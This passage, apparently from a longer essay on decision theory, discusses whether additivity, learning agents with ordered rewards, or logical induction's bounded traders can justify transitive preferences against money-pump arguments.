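In the theory of desirable gambles, we can say that Alice prefers one gamble to another if she would accept the first in exchange for the second. If she would swap B for A and C for B, additivity commits her to making both swaps together, which amounts to swapping C for A. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) allows such sums because it assumes that the agent's utility scale is linear. Additivity thus makes preferences transitive even for people with preferential gaps, but someone with cyclic preferences needn't accept the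 assumption of linear utility.

The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues come closest to learning transitivity. Suppose three options always give rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and an agent repeatedly faces each pair in turn. If it chose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, its average reward would be 0.5, compared with about 0.57 if it always chose the better option. A hypothesis that recommends the better option and promises exactly the reward that option gives will always be right, so the agent has to learn to choose the better option almost every time. Its choices become transitive only because the rewards are already ordered. The academic with three contracts has no such rewards to learn from, unless something other than the three preferences determines how good each contract is.

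Logical induction weakens the Dutch book by limiting the trader's computing power. The same limit on the money pump would leave the academic just as exploitable, because the dean needs hardly any computing power to find a cycle of three known preferences. It would help only people whose cycles are hard to find, for example because two of the options are the same contract in different words and only a long proof would show this. It also wouldn't settle whether someone may refuse a trade they prefer in order to keep to a plan. That question doesn't arise in logical induction, because the reasoner must accept every trade at its published prices.
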